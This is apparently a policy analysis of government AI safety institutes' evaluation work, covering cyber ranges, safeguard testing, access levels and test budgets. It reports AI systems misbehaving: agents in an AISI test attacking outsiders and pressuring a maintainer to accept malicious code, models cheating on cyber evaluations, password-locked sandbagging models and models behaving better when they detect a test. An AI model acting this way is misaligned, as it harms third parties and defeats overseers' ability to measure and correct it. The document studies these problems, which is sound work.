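An institute that released its own model would also be assessing its own work, which ministers created AISI to stop developers doing. Petropoulos and colleagues propose two independent expert boards, one to watch whether the laboratory keeps to its mission and the other to oversee scaling and deployment. These boards could help with the laboratory's own model, but they wouldn't do much to reassure OpenAI or Google, which would have to decide whether to show their unreleased models and training methods to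 a competitor. AISI gets access to companies' models partly because it has nothing to sell, and it could lose more knowledge through worse access than it gained from building its own.

Putting the builders in a separate organisation would reduce the conflict. But unless staff moved between the two organisations, the testers wouldn't learn by doing, which was one of the main reasons to build.

### What public builders have found

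Several public bodies already train large models, so we can look at what safety research has gained from it. The most useful case is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The team published its training data and methods as well as the model.

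The Swiss team also tried a way to stop models reciting their training data. Training software normally scores a model on every token in a passage. The team left a small share of tokens out of the score, so the model never learned to reproduce a whole passage exactly and recited much less. Researchers elsewhere had invented the method and tried it on smaller models. The Swiss team showed that it works in a full training run at this scale, which nobody could have done by testing a finished model. This is a real finding, but it concerns privacy and copyright more than catastrophic risks.

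Japan's National Institute of Informatics has led the training of a model with 172 billion parameters and published the training data. Outsiders can therefore search the data for the source of a behaviour, which they can't do with a closed model. This is valuable for safety research, though the institute's main aim was to build a strong and transparent model for Japanese.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to being both a model developer and a safety institute. It trains its own family of models, InternLM, and has published broad evaluations of the risks of other developers' models. Those evaluations didn't obviously depend on its experience with large-scale training. For SafeWork-R1, one of its best-known safety projects, the lab post-trained open-weight models from other developers.

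This evidence only weakly supports the case for a state body training large models. The best examples come from openness about training data and from a mid-sized training run, not from work at the frontier. But nobody has yet given a public body that trains models AISI's mission and enough money to pursue it, so the lack of major findings is only weak evidence that such a body would fail.

### Training something smaller

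An institute can get many of the benefits of training large models for far less money. The cheapest option is to do more post-training of open-weight models, which AISI already does for elicitation. Staff learn first-hand how grading rules shape a model's behaviour, though they learn little about the main training run. Post-training now matters more to the abilities of new models, so this experience is more useful than it was in 2023.

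Researchers could run matched experiments by training mid-sized models from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²². Isambard-AI could in theory do that in about eight hours, or train 20 versions in a week, each with one change to the data or the method. A model the size of the larger Apertus would take about a month. Real runs are less efficient and other researchers need the machine too, but experiments on this scale are clearly within reach of a public body.

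Governments could also ask more of the builders they already support. In return for public computing time, Britain could ask Cosine for checkpoints, training records and a helpful-only version of its model, and place a few AISI researchers on the team. The EU could ask the same of EUROPA. These builders need public resources, so a government has more bargaining power with them than with OpenAI.

None of this would reveal a hazard that exists only in the most capable models, so the institutes would still need the developers' models for that. Putting 20 people on training experiments would also take up to a fifth of AISI's technical staff, and its budget is flat until 2030.

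## What government testers have found in other companies' models

If good testing required experience training frontier models, AISI and CAISI's lack of it should show in their results. They would miss dangerous abilities, get results that other teams couldn't reproduce, or find only what developers already knew. AISI's cyber evaluations are a good place to start, because hacking is easier to score than most abilities. Testers can check whether the model got into the network.

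### Practice networks

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. In a capture-the-flag task, a model solves one security puzzle and recovers a hidden piece of text as proof. In a cyber range, the model attacks a simulated network, where it has to plan the attack, chain many steps together and recover when one fails.

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network with weak defences and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI's designers left a weak route in it for models to find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in tests that AISI reported in April 2026. A later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

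OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, and completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, though other coverage gives 3. The discrepancy hardly matters because, with ten attempts per model, a difference of one completion is noise, and even a rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck.

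AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Drawing on AISI's technical report, Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time the designers planted no route, so any model that got through would have found one they had not intended.

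| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

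AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, and tested all three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. After twelve successes in a row, we can be fairly confident that the true success rate is above 78 per cent, because at that rate such a run would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

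Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of the result. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to monitor and respond, so the test did not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began with a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a defended network than that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

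It isn't clear that AISI found anything OpenAI had missed. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule this level out, and it gave the model that rating at launch. AISI's result therefore mainly confirmed what the company believed. That confirmation is still useful, because a developer can gain from making its model sound powerful as well as from making it sound safe.

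Other testers can't easily repeat the result, because AISI controls the range and had access to versions of the models without safeguards. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, is the closest thing to a replication, and it also reports a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Irregular used different targets, so its result supports AISI's general finding but doesn't reproduce it.

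The Zero Energy range doesn't seem to have required any experience of training frontier models. It required people who know how to defend a network and how attackers get past the defences, and the British state already employs some of them. AISI expected the range to stay hard for much longer, but two models solved it the first time they tried. If every new model solves a range, testers can still use it to compare the models' speed and cost, but not their capability.

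Cheating is a more general threat to these scores. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that some got the answer without doing the hacking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports results for 22 frontier models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill.

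An earlier audit by NIST, CAISI's parent, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of the logs from a similar benchmark. Kouremetis's headline figure is a share of successful runs, but as a share of all runs it would still be about 15 per cent. The models he tested were probably newer and better at finding shortcuts, so NIST's figure may have been correct at the time. But anyone who relied on it in 2026 would have trusted far too many scores. AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy tests, which at least stopped the models from looking anything up.

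### Safeguards

AISI's safeguard testers check whether someone who wants dangerous help can get it from a model as the public would use it. They worry most about general weaknesses, where a single approach gets past the safeguards for a whole class of dangerous requests. AISI said in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, that it had found such weaknesses in every system it had tested.

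Ways around the models' safeguards had become much harder to find. For requests about biological weapons, AISI's specialists needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. Seven hours of expert work would put off most people, but not a government or a well-funded group. The strength of safeguards still varied a great deal between companies and kinds of harm.

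In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that finds general weaknesses even in the best-defended systems. Once software can search for weaknesses, hours of expert time measure a safeguard's strength less well, so the forty-fold figure may already overstate the improvement. AISI has since begun testing the monitors that developers run internally to catch their own models misbehaving.

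OpenAI and Anthropic have both described repairs they made after government testing. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had been testing its safeguards against biological misuse since May, in both ChatGPT Agent (which operates a computer for the user) and GPT-5. OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access, providing unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the written reasoning of the internal safety monitor, and letting it turn some defences off one at a time. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its engineering, enforcing its policies differently or retraining its filters. Anthropic gave a similar account that month, and said one general weakness had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single fault.

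CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is probably the best example of an institute finding something a developer had missed. CAISI's staff used early access in July 2025 to learn how the system worked, and then tested the released product. They found two new security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. After more work, they showed that an attacker could, in some circumstances, take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

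All of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose the findings to mention and published them while advertising their cooperation with governments. Still, a company has little reason to invent a flaw that would have let strangers impersonate its customers, and OpenAI's quick repair suggests that it took the flaw seriously. CAISI's staff needed conventional computer security skills at least as much as knowledge of AI, and experience training large models seems to have made no difference.

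### Chinese models that anyone can download

CAISI could test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without anyone's consent because they are open-weight. In September 2025 it compared three of them with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

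In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Part of the difference may arise because a company that runs a closed model can add filters around it, while someone who downloads a model gets only its trained refusals. But the comparison is still relevant to the many people who use the downloaded version with nothing added.

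The president had instructed CAISI, in his AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Bureaus of the Commerce Department had reportedly banned DeepSeek from their devices about six months earlier, before this evidence was available. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and because the models are public, a sceptic could rerun most of the benchmarks, which is a big advantage over Zero Energy.

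In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability, according to AISI. A conclusion shared by two institutes is somewhat stronger evidence than one institute's alone, but they worked together, so this was not an independent replication.

### Joint exercises

The international network of institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The United States, Britain and Singapore ran a pilot in November 2024 on an open-weight model from Meta. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity. In the third, in July 2025, the members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber risks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and cared less about particular models' scores.

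These exercises don't necessarily show that all ten institutes can evaluate a frontier model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) checked this by using the published documents to record what each institute did. They separated deciding what to test and how to score it from running the models.

In all three exercises, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the two later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests in the exercise on agents. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. Canada is a rich country, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. The documents also don't show whether the two institutes wanted a different role.

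Kenya's role grew. In the multilingual exercise its staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili, and in the exercise on agents they wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. But they did not run or score those tasks. This mattered for accuracy because the AI systems that graded the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the grading.

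None of the ten institutes in the study trains frontier models, yet some can run an evaluation from beginning to end and others have not shown that they can. They differ in their access to models, computing power and scoring tools, and in their authority to use them. An institute that has only contributed questions to someone else's test would struggle to check a developer's claims on its own, and building a national frontier model would be a needlessly expensive way to fix that.

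### The incident at AISI

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had attacked real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm outside the institute, according to its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

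AISI had run two cyber challenges a total of 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against outsiders without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted to Mythos 5 and 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted without permission in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). That is about a fifth of its runs, compared with about one in eighty for the other models combined.

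The AI Security Institute (AISI) had created the conditions for this. According to its *Incident Report*, staff test models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet, to see what the models can do. Staff had also never told the agents what not to do online, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving their systems and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reported. They declared an incident and ended the tests they were running.

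The agents had been acting since 25 July, but nobody noticed until the fourth day. The AI Security Institute (AISI) then responded quickly and published a long technical report within a week. AISI was already familiar with the danger. In March it had published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out of test environments. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own test environments had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures. Less than three weeks before the incident, its engineers had described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

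This incident is the strongest evidence against AISI's competence, but it is weak evidence that the institute needs to train models. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed similar incidents in their own testing. Years of training frontier models didn't prevent those failures, so a training programme probably wouldn't have prevented the one at AISI. Better monitoring of outgoing traffic and clear limits on what agents may do would have helped much more.

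On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and listed the remaining work. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes improvements to security, monitoring and the isolated environments in which models run. The reasoning behind them is sound, because a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well. The setup mistake in Zero Energy came in November, after these changes. It had no consequences outside the test, but it suggests that configuration is still a weak point.

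AISI also studied the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it repeatedly. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. This was probably not just an honest mistake, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would hurt real people.

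The testers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real. That seems right, because otherwise a tester could explain away almost any bad result in a simulation, and a model could excuse its behaviour just by writing that it suspected a test.

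In late September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the same general kind more often than OpenAI's previous models had. The test grew out of a failure with another company's model. Few developers could have done this, since they don't usually get access to a rival's unreleased systems or want to publish on a rival's faults.

Anthropic ran its own analysis of the incident and agreed with AISI that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that training improved. The other is evaluation awareness, meaning that the newer models behaved well because they could tell they were being tested. This is the only case in the record where not having trained the model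 clearly puts a tester at a disadvantage. An outside tester can vary the simulation and see whether the behaviour changes, but can't look up what Anthropic changed in training between models.

### What changed because of the testing

Developers often thank the institutes and mention them in the documents that accompany new models, and AISI has announced partnerships with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the voice company ElevenLabs. This suggests that companies find the association worthwhile, though that might be because it helps their image rather than because the advice is good. A fix is better evidence that the advice is useful, particularly if the company says what was wrong and when it was fixed. By that standard, the clearest effects are OpenAI's correction of the two flaws that CAISI found, the changes OpenAI made after AISI's reports, and Anthropic's restructured safeguards.

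It is harder to tell whether AISI's tests affected OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 recounts that OpenAI told The Guardian it had released the model after the tests with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. AISI's result may have persuaded OpenAI to be more careful, but OpenAI had already suspected that the model's predecessor might be at the Critical level and might well have taken the same precautions without AISI. In none of these cases did a developer say publicly that an institute's finding had delayed or stopped a release.

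Governments have used the results mostly to warn people. On 15 April 2026 two British ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the warning with AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking systems than any model it had tested before. The letter followed public announcements about what the new models could do, so ministers would probably have written something anyway, but AISI gave them evidence that didn't come from the company selling the model. Similarly, after Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

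In a letter to the prime minister on 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, went well beyond test results and warned that developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also warned that AI could outrun human control, but said they "remain highly uncertain". Uncertainty is appropriate because the pace of this change depends largely on what happens inside the companies, which AISI can measure only indirectly by testing finished models.

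Burnham responded the next day. The Straits Times reported that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, with principles including control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. The letter probably did not prompt all of this, because Burnham had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and planned to speak to OpenAI's. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he had acknowledged risks to national security in the Commons weeks earlier, when MPs asked him about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

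The letter let a prime minister cite his own government's experts for an alarming forecast, along with their doubts about it. Burnham said the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 before acting. By the end of that day, his answer to the letter had placed no new obligation on any developer.

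## How depth of access, time and computing budget change a test's result

A model may fail a dangerous task it is able to do because refusal training hid the ability, or because the testers made too few attempts or ended them too early. Testers can avoid many of these false negatives without training their own model if they have better access to the one they are testing, more time and more computing power.

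### The model, information about it, and time

In early 2024 outside testers of closed models mostly had black-box access, meaning they saw only outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this was too little. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones they pick. The paper called for auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposing case that black-box access is the necessary minimum, works for any kind of model, carries less risk, and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage is less certain now that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

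*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about it, and time. The information covers training data, the settings of the released product, the developer's own tests, and safeguards. The paper defines three levels of access, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

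| Level | What testers can use | What they learn from the developer | Time | Main errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning text, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters switched on or off | Outline of the training data, standing instructions to the model, assurances about internal tests, how the safeguards work | At least 20 working days | Mistaking a refusal or a blocked answer for inability |
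| AL2 | All of AL1, plus token probabilities, filter scores and further training on the testers' own data | Also the methods behind internal tests and more of the product's settings | At least 20 working days | Missing rare or suppressed abilities, and misreading chance variation |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, any kind of further training, and the filters as separate programs | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 working days | Missing abilities or behaviour that none of the tested inputs brings out |

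At AL1, the reasoning text (what a model writes to itself before it answers) can show whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or tried and failed. But the information shared at this level can be very limited. For example, OpenAI once assured METR only that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

Token probabilities, which become available at AL2, can replace a lot of repeated testing. If a model assigns a 2 per cent probability to the right answer to a short question, testers can read that number directly instead of sampling hundreds of answers. They can't do this for an agent's long task, where success depends on thousands of tokens and on what happens along the way. Further training is more widely useful, because it can bring back an ability that earlier training suppressed. Such training often counts as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues put the simpler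 kinds at AL2 because developers had already offered them.

At AL3, testers can also study activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and gradients (which show how its output would change if its parameters changed slightly). As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach".

Access has been uneven in practice. AISI and CAISI have had some AL2 access for testing safeguards, including filter scores and details of how the filters work. But AISI and Apollo Research had at most a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Giving testers more information doesn't make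 up for this, since they would have no time to use it.

The three levels are useful terms for describing access, but they are based on published documents and expert opinion, so they don't prove that deeper access gives better results. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

### More tries, and longer ones

If a model can complete a dangerous task on 2 per cent of tries, and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18 per cent for ten tries and 98 per cent for 200. A team that stops after ten will therefore usually conclude that the model can't do the task. The team needs 149 tries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

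Testers have the reverse problem when they see no successes. After ten failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true success rate is below about 26 per cent. After 200 failures, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent.

A success rate of 1 or 2 per cent may be enough for an attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a hacking task that a model completes once in a hundred tries, at $1 a try. An attacker would spend $100 on average to succeed once, which many could easily afford.

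Repeating a test protects against bad luck, but if every try ends before the model can finish, 200 tries will fail just as ten would. Testers usually limit each try by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. The testers warned that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million.

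If those rates applied to a single task, ten short tries would reveal the ability 40 per cent of the time, and ten long ones would reveal it 97 per cent of the time. About 70 short tries would match the ten long ones and use fewer tokens in total, but only if the model sometimes finishes within the short limit. No number of short tries would have been enough for the roughly 8 per cent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks that were out of reach until the limit rose above 10 million tokens.

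In July 2026, AISI extended this into a general warning about small computing budgets. For cyber tasks, it estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. A small budget therefore makes models look weaker and progress look slower. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that this matters to governments because low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model.

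Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most worrying. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

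Larger budgets don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the full study behind much of the July warning, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared typical published budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
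| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains in software partly reflect budgets that were already large, but that doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where the larger budget was more than 600 times the usual one. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, it also helped more when the software reported whether each answer was right, with a gain of 15.5 points compared with 8.3 without that feedback. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so the gain with feedback is probably more relevant to cyber risk than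 to areas where mistakes show up late or not at all.

The AI Security Institute's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five tries at each of the 71 tasks in its narrow cyber suite would cost about $3,600, and 200 tries at each would cost about $142,000. The institute could afford that for an important model, but not for every model and every kind of risk. To save money, it has built a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. It is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

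A shortage of time is harder to fix with money. Testers can run many copies at once, but GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours for Zero Energy. If the first batch reveals a mistake in the setup, a one-week window leaves time for about three more at most.

### When deeper access changed the score

The clearest experiment on depth of access tested methods for removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues, including AISI staff, applied eight of these methods to a small open-weight model. They then tried to recover the knowledge in two ways, by changing only the model's inputs and by altering the model itself.

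The original model answered 70 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Its score fell to 26 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, after researchers applied the method that scored best overall for removing the knowledge while keeping the model useful. The best attempt to recover the knowledge by changing only the inputs raised the score to 28 per cent, so a black-box tester would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Testers who could alter the model raised the score to 66 per cent, nearly the original level.

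In 64 of the 65 versions tested, further training recovered at least as much knowledge as the best published input-only technique. AISI also contributed private input-only techniques that most of the team couldn't see. Further training matched or beat those in 60 versions, so skilled black-box testers recovered more in only five.

All 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. The higher score, 66 per cent, is directly relevant to an open-weight model, which users can train further. Users of a closed model usually have much less freedom to do this, so for a closed model the score would be a cautious estimate of what some future technique might recover, not a measure of what users can do today. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) similarly argues that being able to control a model's behaviour from the inside does not imply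 that anyone could get the same behaviour with a prompt. An institute that reports a white-box result as if it were an ordinary user's result would overstate the risk.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Better tests of ability won't help much if the model is deliberately underperforming. Black-box testers will have difficulty noticing this, because a model that imitates a weaker model's mistakes produces the same kind of output as a model that is actually weaker.

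*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise, led by AISI, to see whether testers could catch models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models based on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. The team trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might mislead the testers. A second team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

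In the first phase, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and study activations, but couldn't train the models. They spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which let them catch the sandbagger they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

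The exercise went better as a test of elicitation. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the relevant test restored its full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to an institute that wants to know what a model can do, because it can measure the ability after the extra training without knowing why the first score was low. It needs a firmer answer about the cause if it wants to know whether the model is trustworthy.

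Activations were useful but hard to interpret. The testers searched for signs of deception with probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests, but they also gave false alarms in response to honest models' odd habits. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that models that learned to sandbag on their own might be harder to fix than models deliberately locked with a password. The exercise involved only ten models, including those in an easier practice round, and one team of testers, so it gives no reliable detection rate.

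Evaluation awareness causes a different problem. A fully capable model may still behave better in the test than it would in use. Testers sometimes find signs of this awareness in a model's reasoning text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

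A model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters, and found an internal signal in each that separated test questions from ordinary users' requests. At the best point in the model, the signal correctly ranked a pair containing one of each more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet when the models answered questions from an honesty test, another AI model graded at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs as showing no sign of awareness. The signal's strength on a given question also poorly predicted whether the model would mention the test.

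This does not show that the signal changed the models' behaviour. The signal may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and real users' requests. But in most of the models where the researchers tried it, pushing the activations towards the "test" side made the models mention testing more often, so the signal has some influence on what they write. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out awareness of being tested.

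Researchers with access to activations can suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude 4.5, which had given almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. Unsafe behaviour increased, and in one trial 8 per cent of the responses were misaligned. The intervention might have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8 per cent is not an estimate of how it behaves with real users. The increase is still a good reason not to take the near-zero result at face value, and black-box testers could not have run the experiment. They can make their tests more realistic, but they can't check directly whether the model recognised them as tests.

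### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons to be careful with this access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) was published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Google supported the project, and the authors drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. They rated how much each kind of access would help someone steal a model, rebuild its abilities, tamper with it, get past its safeguards or misuse it. They also rated the risk of accidents, stolen passwords and access that someone forgot to cancel.

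Even black-box access carries some risk, because a competitor can train an imitation on a model's answers. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have done this with its models. Access to a model's parameters makes the model itself much easier to steal. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Detailed information about training could also help a rival build a similar model.

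Hurel and colleagues consider write access, the ability to change a model's parameters or safeguards, the most dangerous kind of access. But further training is a form of write access, and it did the most to uncover hidden abilities in Che and Taylor's experiments. Much of the risk is that someone could secretly alter a model that other people go on to use. If testers work on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, their changes can't reach the public version. The developer still has to stop anyone from stealing or misusing that copy, which may have no working safeguards.

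The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper describes some of the threats as hypothetical. It also excludes access by government regulators, so the map applies to the AI Security Institute (AISI) only by analogy. A state institute may have better security and staff vetting than a small non-profit, but foreign intelligence services also have more reason to target it. The July 2026 incident at AISI shows that accidents are a concern too.

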